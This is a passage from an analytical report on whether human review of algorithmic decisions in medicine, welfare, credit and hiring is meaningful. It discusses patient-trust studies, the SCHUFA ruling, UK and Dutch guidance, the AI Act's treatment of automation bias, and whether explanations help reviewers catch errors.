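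If people wanted the clinician only to prevent errors, she should matter less to them as the AI makes fewer errors. The published results are averages over all levels of accuracy, so they don't show whether people reasoned this way. Respondents also may not have thought of the clinician as a reviewer, because the description said only that she would be present during the visit. A patient might want her there to answer questions or treat the rash.

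Respondents were no less likely to choose an AI trained on data from disproportionately white, male and wealthy people than one whose training data they knew nothing about. Either the information didn't bother them or they had assumed the unknown data was just as bad.

*Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* also found that evidence of accuracy made patients more willing to choose an AI. Americans chose between a human doctor and an AI clinic, and 47.1% chose the clinic. Evidence that the AI was more accurate than specialists multiplied the odds of choosing it by 1.48, while a recommendation from the patient's own doctor multiplied them by 1.25. Starting from 47%, these effects would raise the share choosing the AI to about 57% and 53%, respectively. The margins of error overlap, so the accuracy evidence may not have been more persuasive than the recommendation.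 Patients also heard about that evidence from their own doctor, so part of its effect may have come from their trust in the doctor. The recommendation result isn't direct evidence about human review, because a doctor who recommends an AI isn't checking its output.

These results suggest that people respond to accuracy at least as much as to a clinician's presence, if someone tells them about the accuracy and they believe it. Bracic and colleagues point out that patients rarely get this information. Patients can usually see, however, whether a doctor is in the room.

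### Patients prefer a doctor who makes up her own mind first

Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, tested whether patients care how a doctor uses AI. In two experiments, with 489 and 570 people in Germany, participants imagined four visits to an eye doctor. Depending on the version, the doctor used no AI, an AI that highlighted features of the eye scan, or an AI that also suggested a diagnosis. The experiments show how AI affects trust in a doctor's decision, but because neither included an AI working alone, they can't show whether involving a doctor changes trust in AI.

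In the first experiment, participants' trust in the decision averaged 5.28 out of 7 without AI and 5.37 when the AI only highlighted features, a difference that could be due to chance. Trust fell to 5.00 when the AI suggested a diagnosis. However, participants were about equally willing to follow the advice in all three versions.

The second experiment also varied when the doctor looked at the AI's diagnosis. Trust averaged 4.87 when she looked at it together with the scan. When she reached her own view first, trust averaged 5.35, about the same as without AI. Timing again had no clear effect on whether people would follow her advice. The doctor always found something worrying in these stories, so Schaffernak and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to act on her advice to be on the safe side.

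Most participants were part-time students in their twenties, a poor match for glaucoma patients. The researchers also excluded a third of the participants in the second experiment, mostly for misremembering how the doctor had used the AI. Including them made little difference to the results, but their mistakes suggest that real patients may not notice such details either.

Several participants sensibly worried that an AI's wrong diagnosis could bias a doctor who hadn't yet formed her own, so they preferred that doctors judge first. But doctors who judged first did no better than the others in either the heart-sound study or Everett and colleagues' trial. A hospital that tells patients its doctors always judge first might therefore gain trust without making better diagnoses.

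People can also trust a doctor less for using AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated doctors as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic if the description mentioned that the doctors used AI, even if only for administration. Participants were also less willing to make an appointment with those doctors.

### Do the proposed reasons hold up?

Langer, Baum and Laux list several reasons why a human might make people more comfortable with AI. People may expect her to catch errors, show empathy, take responsibility or be open to persuasion, and she may make the process feel more familiar. They cite research for these reasons but don't test them, and the patient studies test only some of them.

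Reis and colleagues' participants did not rate reviewed advice as more reliable, which they should have done if they expected the reviewer to catch errors. The German participants' comments fit that expectation better, since they saw an independent doctor as protection against a wrong diagnosis. In Edwards and colleagues' survey of patients, about 67% agreed that AI "always produces accurate and appropriate text and images", yet 95% said that human involvement was at least somewhat important. At least 62% must therefore have given both answers and, unless they answered carelessly, also wanted a human for some reason other than catching errors.

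Empathy is no better an explanation in the experiments with written advice, where adding a doctor to the AI didn't make the advice seem more empathetic. Perhaps people don't credit a doctor with warmth for editing a text behind the scenes. Schaffernak and colleagues measured a related worry, that the doctor would neglect the patient's particular circumstances. Among participants whose doctor used a diagnostic AI, this worry was weaker when she judged first (3.07 out of 7) than when she saw everything at once (3.46). Trust changed along with the worry, so the experiment can't show whether one caused the other.

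None of these experiments tested whether people trust human review more when someone is responsible for mistakes. A simple test would describe the same review to two groups and tell only one of them that a named doctor would answer for any mistake. The experiments also didn't test whether people value having someone to persuade. People may well think a human is easier to persuade, but someone who reads a single written answer has nobody to argue with. Having someone to persuade probably matters more when people dispute a decision that has gone against them.

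Some evidence suggests that people don't want human review mainly because AI is new to them. Edwards and colleagues found that more human involvement went with more trust regardless of how familiar patients were with AI. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, psychiatrists who knew more about AI tended to rate AI-written summaries less favourably, though very few of the psychiatrists knew much about it. Attitudes could still change as people get used to better systems. The survey by Edwards and colleagues dates from March 2024, and the patients who thought human involvement unimportant tended to be younger.

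A reviewer may also affect trust less than the content of the advice does. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people found advice more credible if it came from a nurse than from an AI, but whether the advice seemed intuitive mattered more. A good reviewer could therefore lower patients' trust by replacing a plausible mistake with correct advice that surprises them.

### A person who only appears to decide

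When people trust a decision because a human was involved, they are relying on what they can see of her role. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, separate whether a human appears to be involved in a decision from whether she really has any influence over it:

| | A human has real influence | No human has real influence |
|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to be involved** | "Manifest humanity": a doctor makes a diagnosis with the help of a scan | "Skeuomorphic humanity": a clerk announces a result she can't change |
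| **No human appears to be involved** | "Faux automation": workers type up receipts for an app that claims to read them automatically | "Full automation": a machine draws lottery numbers |

A skeuomorph is a design feature that imitates an older object after losing its function, such as the shutter click of a phone camera. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser apply the idea to people, using the example of a clerk at an American vehicle registration office who refuses a digital insurance card because the rules demand a paper one. A driver will naturally try to reason with her because she looks as if she could make an exception, but she has no authority to make one, so arguing with her is futile.

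The driver's trust is unwarranted because it rests on a power the clerk doesn't have. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues argue that this does harm in two ways. People believe they can object when they can't, and the public may passively accept automation it would otherwise have questioned. Hidden human work causes the opposite confusion, because people blame an algorithm for employees' mistakes.

They acknowledge that real cases come in degrees, and that people may know a human is involved but misunderstand her role. Misplaced trust in human review probably comes from this misunderstanding more often than from cases like the clerk's, where the reviewer has no power to change the decision. For example, a doctor may be able to change any plan but approve every one after a glance. Her patients know that a human is involved, but may think she reviews the plans more carefully than she does.

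The appearance of human involvement can also be useful. A human face can help people get used to a new system, and many people think a human should deliver a terrible prognosis even if a machine produced it. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues retell a possibly apocryphal story that cake mix sold better once bakers had to add an egg themselves. Making small changes to an algorithm's forecasts may give people a similar sense of involvement.

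To separate harmless appearances from harmful ones, one can ask whether the trust would survive an accurate description of what the human does. A patient may still be glad that a doctor broke the news after learning that software made the prognosis, but the driver at the registration office would lose hope in the clerk on learning that she can't change anything. *Strange Loops* is a conceptual article and has no data on how often people misjudge a reviewer's role or how much trust depends on it.

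### Do oversight rules make bad systems respectable?

Misplaced trust can affect governments as well as individuals. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight. Governments worry about algorithms that make mistakes or ignore individual circumstances, so they allow an algorithm on condition that a human oversees it. Green argues that if humans can't correct the algorithm's faults, this condition removes the objection to it but leaves the faults in place, and an agency can adopt a system that it would otherwise have had to improve or abandon. Green adds that the same rules let agencies shift blame on to frontline staff.

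Green's best example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. There is no point in showing judges a score that may never change a sentence. But a score can only improve sentences by changing some of them, and then its accuracy and fairness matter a great deal.

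Austria's public employment service used an algorithm to help decide what support to offer jobseekers. It praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but when people raised concerns, it described the algorithm as only a second opinion that staff would review. Both descriptions could be accurate, but an agency that switches between them when convenient gets credit for the algorithm's strengths without having to answer for its weaknesses.

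Green's claim that people mostly fail at oversight is a fair reading of many experiments, though he acknowledges the hotline workers in Allegheny County as an exception. He has less evidence for his claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems. His examples show a court and an agency using human oversight to defend an algorithm, but they don't show how many agencies would have dropped their algorithms if the law hadn't offered this defence. Some might have used the same algorithm with no human involved.

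Part of his argument doesn't depend on reviewers failing. Opponents of police facial recognition often object to the surveillance itself. A reviewer who caught every false match wouldn't address that objection and would even make the system easier to defend. Error rates can't settle a dispute about whether the government should be doing something at all.

Green doesn't propose simply removing the humans. He wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it, in two stages. An agency would first write a report on whether the algorithm is appropriate. Some uses would be banned outright. For the rest, the answer would depend on how reliable the algorithm is and how much individual judgment the decision needs:

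- If the algorithm is reliable and the decision needs little judgment, the algorithm can do most or all of the work.
- If the algorithm is unreliable and the decision needs a lot of judgment, humans should decide alone.
- In the other two cases, humans should decide by default, and the algorithm should play a part only if rigorous research shows that it helps.

The report would also need evidence that people can do the oversight the agency plans. Green suggests testing this in laboratory experiments, first with members of the public and then with the professionals who would do the job, and monitoring their overrides once the system is in use. In the second stage, the agency would publish the report and wait for democratic approval. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has similarly required city departments to get the council's permission for surveillance technology since 2018. State and federal agencies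 could invite public comments and respond to them, as they already do when they write regulations.

The proposal's main advantage is that an agency would have to find out whether its reviewers catch errors before relying on them. But testing would be slow and costly for a small agency, and reviewers may behave differently in a laboratory than at work. The agency also wouldn't have to show that human decisions, the default in most cases, are any good. And public approval could repeat the original mistake, because many people like the idea of a human reviewer whether or not she is effective. The council or the public would need to see her correction rate and false override rate, as well as an assurance that cases will have a reviewer.

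### Could misplaced trust still do good?

Langer, Baum and Laux point out that the EU's AI Act is also meant to encourage people to adopt AI. This suggests a reply to Green. Even if a human reviewer doesn't improve a system, having one may persuade more people to use it, which is a benefit if the system is better than what they would otherwise use.

Suppose that unaided humans get 80% of decisions right and that adding a reviewer raises the share of decisions made with a system from 50% to 70%. Consider a good system that is 90% accurate, which review lowers to 89.5%, as in the earlier welfare example, and a poor one that is 70% accurate, which review leaves unchanged. All of these numbers are illustrative:

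| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions made with the system | 50% | 70% |
| Accuracy of the good system | 90% | 89.5% |
| **Accuracy of all decisions, good system** | **85%** | **86.65%** |
| Accuracy of the poor system | 70% | 70% |
| **Accuracy of all decisions, poor system** | **75%** | **73%** |

The good system now handles 70% of decisions with 89.5% accuracy, and humans make the other 30% with 80% accuracy, so overall accuracy is 86.65%. The reviewer makes the system slightly less accurate but improves the overall result, because more decisions move from humans to the more accurate system. With the poor system, her presence increases use by the same amount, but decisions move to a system that is less accurate than the humans. Overall accuracy therefore falls by two percentage points, even though she does no harm to any decision she sees.

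In general, suppose the system's accuracy is *s* without review and *r* with it, unaided humans have accuracy *h*, and review raises the share of decisions made with the system from *u* to *v*. Overall accuracy improves if *v*(*r* − *h*) is greater than *u*(*s* − *h*). With the other numbers in the example fixed, review could lower the good system's accuracy to about 87.1% before the benefit disappeared. Review would have to raise the poor system's accuracy from 70% to about 72.9% to make up for the wider use.

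The result depends on how many more people use the system, and a rise of 20 points is generous. Sele and Chugunova found a rise of 7 points among people who could make the changes themselves. If review raised use of the good system from 50% to 57%, overall accuracy would improve by only about 0.4 points. If review didn't raise use at all, as Reis, Reis and Kunde's results suggest might happen among patients, accuracy would fall from 85% to 84.75%. None of these studies measured whether hospitals or agencies use a system more once it has a reviewer, and patients often have no say in whether it is used.

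Credible information about accuracy may also be a better way than human review to get people to use a good system. Bracic and colleagues' results suggest that it could persuade at least some patients. If people used the 90% system for 70% of decisions without review, overall accuracy would be 87%, higher than with the reviewer. Accuracy information would also discourage people from using the poor system, whereas a reviewer whose effectiveness nobody has measured can make both systems look equally safe.

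## What happens when reviewers lack the time or authority to change a decision?

A reviewer who lacks the time or authority to change a decision will usually leave the algorithm's output as it is. The decision may then count as automated under European and British data protection law, even though a person signed it. If the decision turns out badly, the reviewer may still take the blame.

### Permission to disagree

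A reviewer has formal power to override if the rules let her change the output, and practical power if her employer also organises the work so that she can realistically use that permission.

Suppose a benefits officer has to close 60 files in an eight-hour day, or one every eight minutes. Agreeing with the system takes one click, but disagreeing requires a written justification that takes 20 minutes, as long as two and a half other files. She will miss her target if she disagrees often, even if her manager has never told her to agree with the system. Asking reviewers to justify only their disagreements makes agreement the quicker option, though the rule looks like sensible record-keeping.

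Fear of blame can have the same effect. Let *p* be the officer's estimate of the probability that the system is wrong about a case. She gets an amount of blame *m* if she follows the system when it is wrong, and *k* if she overrides it when it is right. Overriding reduces her expected blame only if *p* × *m* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *k*, that is, if *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + *m*). If both mistakes bring equal blame, overriding reduces her expected blame whenever she thinks the system is probably wrong. But if a mistaken override brings nine times as much blame, she has to be more than 90% sure that the system is wrong. Officers don't do this calculation at work, but they do notice which mistakes get their colleagues into trouble.

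Reviewers also need competence. An officer with plenty of time and a tolerant manager still can't do much if she doesn't understand what the system measured. In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, said reviewers needed the "authority and competence" to go against a recommendation and confidence that nobody would penalise them for doing so, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

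Obstacles like these don't always stop people. The hotline workers in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to decline investigations that the tool had labelled mandatory, and they still declined 34% of them.

### Cigna, Poland and Michigan

In many American states, a doctor has to review a health insurance claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* how the insurer Cigna handled this step. A program compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures that Cigna considered acceptable for it, and doctors signed off on rejecting the mismatched claims in batches. Over two months in 2022, they rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

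Cigna called the report biased and incomplete, and said the system was meant to speed up payments for routine screenings. The figures don't show that the rejections were wrong, because a program can correctly check a diagnosis against a list on its own. But nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors can hardly have used their medical judgment.

Poland's job centres began profiling unemployed people in 2014. A computer sorted them into three groups, which determined what help they could get, and people in the third group could get very little. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that they did so in 0.58% of cases. The foundation suggested that clerks lacked the time to think about the result, feared repercussions from their supervisors or believed the process was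 objective. The government abolished the system after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of its legal basis.

Michigan's unemployment agency is the clearest of the three cases because its reviewers let false accusations of fraud through. An audit found that 44% of the accusations they took part in were wrong, but its error rates don't show whether the reviewers lacked time, authority or skill.

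### Does a low override rate prove that nobody is checking?

The Polish clerks changed 0.58% of the computer's results. That rate alone doesn't show whether their review was meaningful. If the computer had chosen the right group for 99.42% of people, a perfect reviewer would have changed the same share. Clerks who read nothing and occasionally changed a result by mistake could also have produced that rate.

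The override rate becomes much more informative once somebody has measured the system's error rate independently. Reviewers can't correct more errors than they make overrides, so the correction rate can't be higher than the override rate divided by the system's error rate. With overrides in 0.58% of cases, these are the limits:

| Share of the system's outputs that are wrong | Highest possible correction rate |
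|---|---|
| 0.58% | 100% |
| 2% | 29% |
| 10% | 5.8% |
| 20% | 2.9% |

If the Polish system was wrong about one person in ten, clerks' overrides corrected at most about 6% of its mistakes. But its error rate would be hard to establish, since people can reasonably disagree about which group an unemployed person belongs in. Clerks could perhaps also have changed a result without an override, by recording an answer differently.

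In 2019, the ICO sensibly advised organisations to flag reviewers who both routinely agreed with a system and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs. Frequent agreement was a reason to look more closely at the review. Records of how long a reviewer had a file open, or which documents she read, could then help to establish whether she had assessed the case. These records are better evidence of a token review than of a real one, since a file can stay open while nobody is reading it.

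### A credit score that counts as a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that supplies banks and other firms with scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. After it passed on negative information about a woman known in court as OQ, a lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

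A company can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's rule on solely automated decisions, even if it leaves the last step to somebody else. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) established this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. It held that "decision" in Article 22 was broad enough to include a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its credit scores automatically. The scores affected applicants significantly because, according to the German court that had referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The CJEU therefore treated calculating the score as an automated decision in its own right.

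The CJEU also worried about a gap in people's protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bank would have to explain the logic behind a score it hadn't calculated and generally didn't understand, while SCHUFA, which did understand it, would not. The judges added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless one of the article's exceptions applies.

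The ruling doesn't specify how closely a lender has to follow a score before the score becomes a decision. Following it in "almost all cases" is enough, but following it in 80% of cases might not be. The ruling also concerned two separate organisations, so it doesn't directly settle what happens when an employee reviews her own employer's system. Laux and Ruschemeier read it broadly in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, arguing that a decision can still count as automated if the algorithm's output was decisive, even when the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise.

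If they are right, a low override rate matters more in law than as evidence of careless review. A bank clerk might read every application carefully and find that the score was nearly always right. Her agreement would not be evidence that she was careless, but it could still show that the score was decisive.

### What counts as meaningful in Britain and the Netherlands

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. As Emma Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles have applied since 5 February 2026 and don't affect earlier decisions. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it.

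The consequences are milder than in the EU. A British organisation can generally make solely automated decisions if it informs people about the decision, lets them make representations, offers human intervention and lets them contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health information.

The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM means automated decision-making, sets out what makes a reviewer's involvement meaningful. She should:

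- review the decision at a point where she can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects reviewers to meet these criteria in every person's case. Spot checks aren't enough because they leave some people's decisions unreviewed. Review also has to happen before the decision takes effect, and helping to design the system doesn't count as review. The criteria don't include a minimum time per case, although a reviewer with 1.2 seconds for each could hardly meet the last one.

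The guidance doesn't appear to be final yet. The ICO closed its consultation on 29 May 2026, and *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising that the regulator published on 13 November, still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. (By then the regulator had a new legal form. The government announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) that a body called the Information Commission had taken over the ICO's functions.)

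The Dutch data protection authority published guidance in July 2025, after a public consultation. According to the Dutch government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), human intervention should serve a practical purpose and not be merely symbolic. The authority gives organisations examples and questions about people, technology, design, process and governance. Its guidance is less of a pass-or-fail test than the British list, but it covers more of the organisation. A well-trained reviewer can still fail, through no fault of her own, because of a badly designed screen or an unrealistic schedule.

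### Employers who thought a human was deciding

For its report on automated recruitment, *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers that volunteered to talk to it between March 2025 and January 2026. Most thought their tools only supported human decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected candidates themselves. But the ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions.

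Hiring managers paid attention to high-scoring candidates, but the evidence often suggested that they were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring ones. The chapter on *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a manager whose tool rates candidates red, amber or green. She was trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers these rejections solely automated, but a successful candidate in the same round may have had a proper human review.

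These findings come from voluntary conversations, not an audit, so they can't show what share of British employers work this way. Employers who were confident about their hiring may have been more willing to volunteer, so practice elsewhere could be worse. The ICO didn't examine whether the rejected candidates would have been good at the job.

Still, the findings cast doubt on official statistics. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the ICO's assessment of its draft guidance, cites a government survey in which only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported automated decision-making. It explains that many organisations classify their systems as decision support, and infers that automated decisions are rare because people often remain involved. But the recruitment report shows that employers can be wrong about whether their systems only support decisions,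 so the true figure may well be higher. In another survey in the assessment, 84% of organisations that use AI said that they check its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. These figures call for the same caution, because a manager who glances at a red candidate could honestly say that she checks the output.

### A recruiter approves a ranked list

A company might receive 10,000 applications for 100 jobs, a ratio the ICO uses as an example. A tool scores every applicant's answers and ranks the applicants. A recruiter then invites the top 300 to interviews and rejects the other 9,700. The tool is making a decision because it evaluates each person. In the ICO's view, software that enforces a simple requirement, such as the right to work in the UK, wouldn't be.

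The outcome under the law depends on what the recruiter does before she clicks:

| What the recruiter does | Under the British draft guidance | Under a broad reading of SCHUFA |
|---|---|---|
| Approves the whole list unread | Solely automated for all 10,000 | Automated for all 10,000 |
| Reads the top 300 and glances at the rest | Solely automated for 9,700 | Automated for at least the 9,700 |
| Also reads 200 of the rejected applications, chosen at random | Solely automated for 9,500 | Automated for at least the 9,500 |
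| Weighs every application and CV herself, but nearly always agrees with the ranking | Meaningful human involvement | Possibly still automated |

The last row applies only if she has the training and authority to change the ranking. The two approaches differ there because the British guidance is about what the reviewer does, while the SCHUFA ruling is about how much the score determines the result. EU courts could still read SCHUFA more narrowly and accept a careful recruiter's review as enough, especially where one organisation runs the whole process.

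Under the Dutch headings, it also matters whether the reviewer's screen shows the applicants' answers or only their ranks, and whether anyone monitors how she works.

At five minutes each, the reviewer can read the top 300 applications in 25 hours. The other 9,700 would take her 808 hours, or about 20 weeks of full-time work. The company probably bought the tool to avoid this work, so it is unlikely to give her the time. The ICO found the same conflict between efficiency and review, most noticeably when employers rejected people. British employers can either give every candidate a real review or provide the safeguards for automated decisions, and the safeguards look much cheaper for this company.

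### The incentive to have somebody sign

A company that likes neither option could call the recruiter's click a human decision. In the EU, it has a strong incentive to do so. If a decision isn't solely automated, Article 22's prohibition doesn't apply, so the company doesn't need to qualify for an exception. It also avoids the duties attached to automated decisions, such as offering human intervention and explaining the logic involved.

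The law grants these advantages only when a human is really involved, but Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible to prove from outside that a human really made a decision. A rejected applicant sees the same email whether the recruiter spent five minutes on her application or none. The ICO found that many employers had not put the safeguards in place because they didn't think they were making automated decisions. Someone rejected by an openly automated system may therefore have more rights in practice than someone rejected by a recruiter who never read the application.

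A manager may sincerely believe that her staff review every case, particularly if she has never measured how long they spend on one. The incentive still has an effect, because she has little reason to find out whether they do.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. The change would turn the article's prohibition into a permission with conditions, according to EDRi's *Beyond Simplification*. It would also widen the exception for contracts, because automation could count as necessary even if a human could make the same decision. EDRi fears that automated decisions would become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

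A rule that allowed more automated decisions could in principle reduce the incentive for sham review, since companies would gain less from having someone sign off on a decision just to disguise the automation. This would help the people affected only if the conditions attached to the permission gave them meaningful protection.

For now, the existing Article 22 still applies. Neither Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) nor Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists a change to Article 22 among the GDPR amendments that the Council backed in October. The earlier compromise draft also appeared to drop the change, but omission from a summary is weak evidence that the Council did so. The Commission's version could still return in negotiations with the European Parliament.

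### Can a company be obliged to prevent automation bias?

The EU's AI Act addresses nominal review by requiring that reviewers of high-risk systems be able to remain aware of automation bias. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt it will achieve much in its present form.

One problem is that the duty falls on the provider, which develops the system, rather than on the organisation that uses it. A provider can improve the screen and write a warning in the manual, but research also links automation bias to workload, tiredness, training and accountability, which depend on the organisation using the system. A software firm can't do much about a hospital that gives its doctors 30 seconds per scan. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the user's separate duty to assign competent and well-supported people should include tackling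 the causes of bias that the user controls. They call this reading plausible, but the legal text doesn't state it.

Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the Act's duty on automation bias as a duty only to give notice. A sentence in the manual might make a reviewer aware of the bias, but it wouldn't give her more time if she had 60 files to close that day. They think the Act should demand measures that work, because it requires oversight to be effective.

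Proving a breach would be difficult even then. One wrong approval hardly ever shows that a reviewer was biased, since careful people make mistakes too. Rerunning the review as an experiment would be slow and expensive, so courts would probably have to rely on psychologists who examine the working conditions and records, such as the times of a reviewer's decisions.

Sometimes nobody can say what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring tool whose provider promises that the selection rate for any minority group will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool has missed its target. But an employer could reasonably consider the result fair, since EU discrimination law relies less on such statistics than on context, and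 with numbers this small, selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. So if a recruiter approves the list, it is hard to prove that she deferred too much to the tool.

The Act might even encourage the opposite mistake. It mentions automation bias but not algorithm aversion, so a cautious provider could design its system to encourage reviewers to disagree with it. If reviewers then overturned correct outputs, the harm would fall on the organisation using the system and the people it decides about, not on the provider.

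Human review can also help a system escape these duties altogether. Providers may assess for themselves that certain systems on the Act's high-risk list don't pose a significant risk. One ground is that the system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that reviewers may defer to such a system anyway, and that the Act sets no standard for verifying what they do. (The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile individuals, so the recruiter's tool would probably remain high-risk.)

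They would like the AI Act's technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI. Testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias might be the best safeguard, but they expect little support for requiring such costly tests everywhere. Complying with the Act also wouldn't settle whether a decision counts as automated under the GDPR. A company could warn its reviewers about automation bias, train them well and still make automated decisions under Article 22 if the algorithm's output decides the case.

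### Who takes the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), M.C. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame when something goes wrong, even if they had little control over what happened. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the person absorbs the blame and the technology is protected.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room led the operators to think the valve had closed, but it only showed that the system had sent the signal to close it. They then reduced the emergency cooling, which made things worse. Early accounts emphasised the operators' errors. The operators did make errors, but they lacked the information they needed to run the plant safely,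 even though they had the formal power to run it.

The Michigan reviewers, the Polish clerks and the recruiter with 10,000 applications all risk ending up in this position. Each is named on the file and could have changed the result by pressing a button. After a scandal, an organisation can truthfully say so, but it is harder to tell from the file whether the employee had time to find out that the result needed changing.

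Elish's cases are a few well-known accidents, so they show how blame can shift but not how often it does. Some reviewers also deserve part of the blame, such as a doctor who had half an hour for a case and spent it on her phone. But the AI Act's emphasis on awareness could make the problem worse for reviewers who don't deserve it. If a company has trained its reviewers to watch for automation bias and one of them misses an error, the company can say that it warned her.

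## Do explanations help reviewers find errors?

A reviewer with the time and authority to change a decision still has to work out which decisions are wrong. In several experiments, explanations of an AI's outputs changed how often people accepted them but didn't make people better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Explanations seem most useful when they point to something the reviewer can check for herself.

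### What can a reviewer check in a loan refusal?

Suppose a bank's system refuses someone a loan, partly because its data shows two missed payments last year. In fact, another customer with the same name missed them. The bank could show its reviewer any of the following:

| What the reviewer sees | In this case | What she can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | Income of €2,400 a month, two missed payments | Payslips and bank statements, which would reveal the mistake |
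| A confidence score | 87% sure that the applicant would default | Nothing in this file |
| The features that weighed most | Missed payments first, then income | Nothing that shows whether the weights are right, though they suggest which input to check first |
| A written rationale | The applicant missed two payments and couldn't afford the instalments | Documents for the facts, but nothing for the prediction |

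A confidence score can still help her decide which files to read closely, provided the bank has checked that outputs with 87% confidence are right about 87% of the time. But if she concentrates on the outputs with the lowest scores, she will probably miss this mistake, because the system gave it a high score.

Some systems also show similar past cases. In an experiment described in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), people guessed someone's profession from a short biography with an AI's help. They also saw two similar biographies and each person's actual profession. The bank could show two similar borrowers and whether they repaid. Those outcomes are facts, but two borrowers are a tiny sample.

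A reviewer can check the facts behind a prediction about a loan applicant, but those facts cannot show whether the applicant would have repaid.

### Following a path through a maze

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people and AI together outperform either alone only if the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. In one example, an AI decides whether a maze has a way through. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze herself, trust the AI or ignore it. If the AI highlights its path, she can quickly check whether it crosses a wall, and she needs to solve the maze herself only if it does.

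Even this check has a limit, because a maze may have a valid path that the AI didn't find. Similarly, if the reviewer discovers that the applicant didn't miss the payments, she knows the reason for the refusal was wrong, but the applicant may still be unable to afford the loan.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. People working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone in all five cases where it did, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, they also did so when shown only the AI's answer and confidence score.

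This pattern may be so clear partly because Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results were public. The five successes also came from mazes and question answering, while many of the failures came from predicting things like reoffending or income, where there is no answer to look up. So the task may matter more than the explanation. Fok and Weld largely accept this, since they think most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation.

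### Professors, teachers and highlighted words

ScienceBlog's *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds* quotes Maria De-Arteaga, who also worked on the Allegheny County hotline study, as saying that explanations don't lead people to make "better quality decisions or fairer decisions". The article is based on *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022), which supports her point about quality but has more complicated findings on fairness.

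The researchers asked 600 members of the public to decide whether each of 14 short biographies described a professor or a teacher, and paid them a small bonus for each right answer. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations, of which eight were right and six wrong. All six errors followed gender stereotypes. The AI mistook three female professors for teachers and three male teachers for professors.

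One group saw no explanation, another saw highlights on words related to the job, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten", and a third saw highlights on words that correlate with gender, such as "husband" or "dance". Both sets of highlights were genuine. The researchers trained two models on different vocabularies and then chose biographies on which the models agreed.

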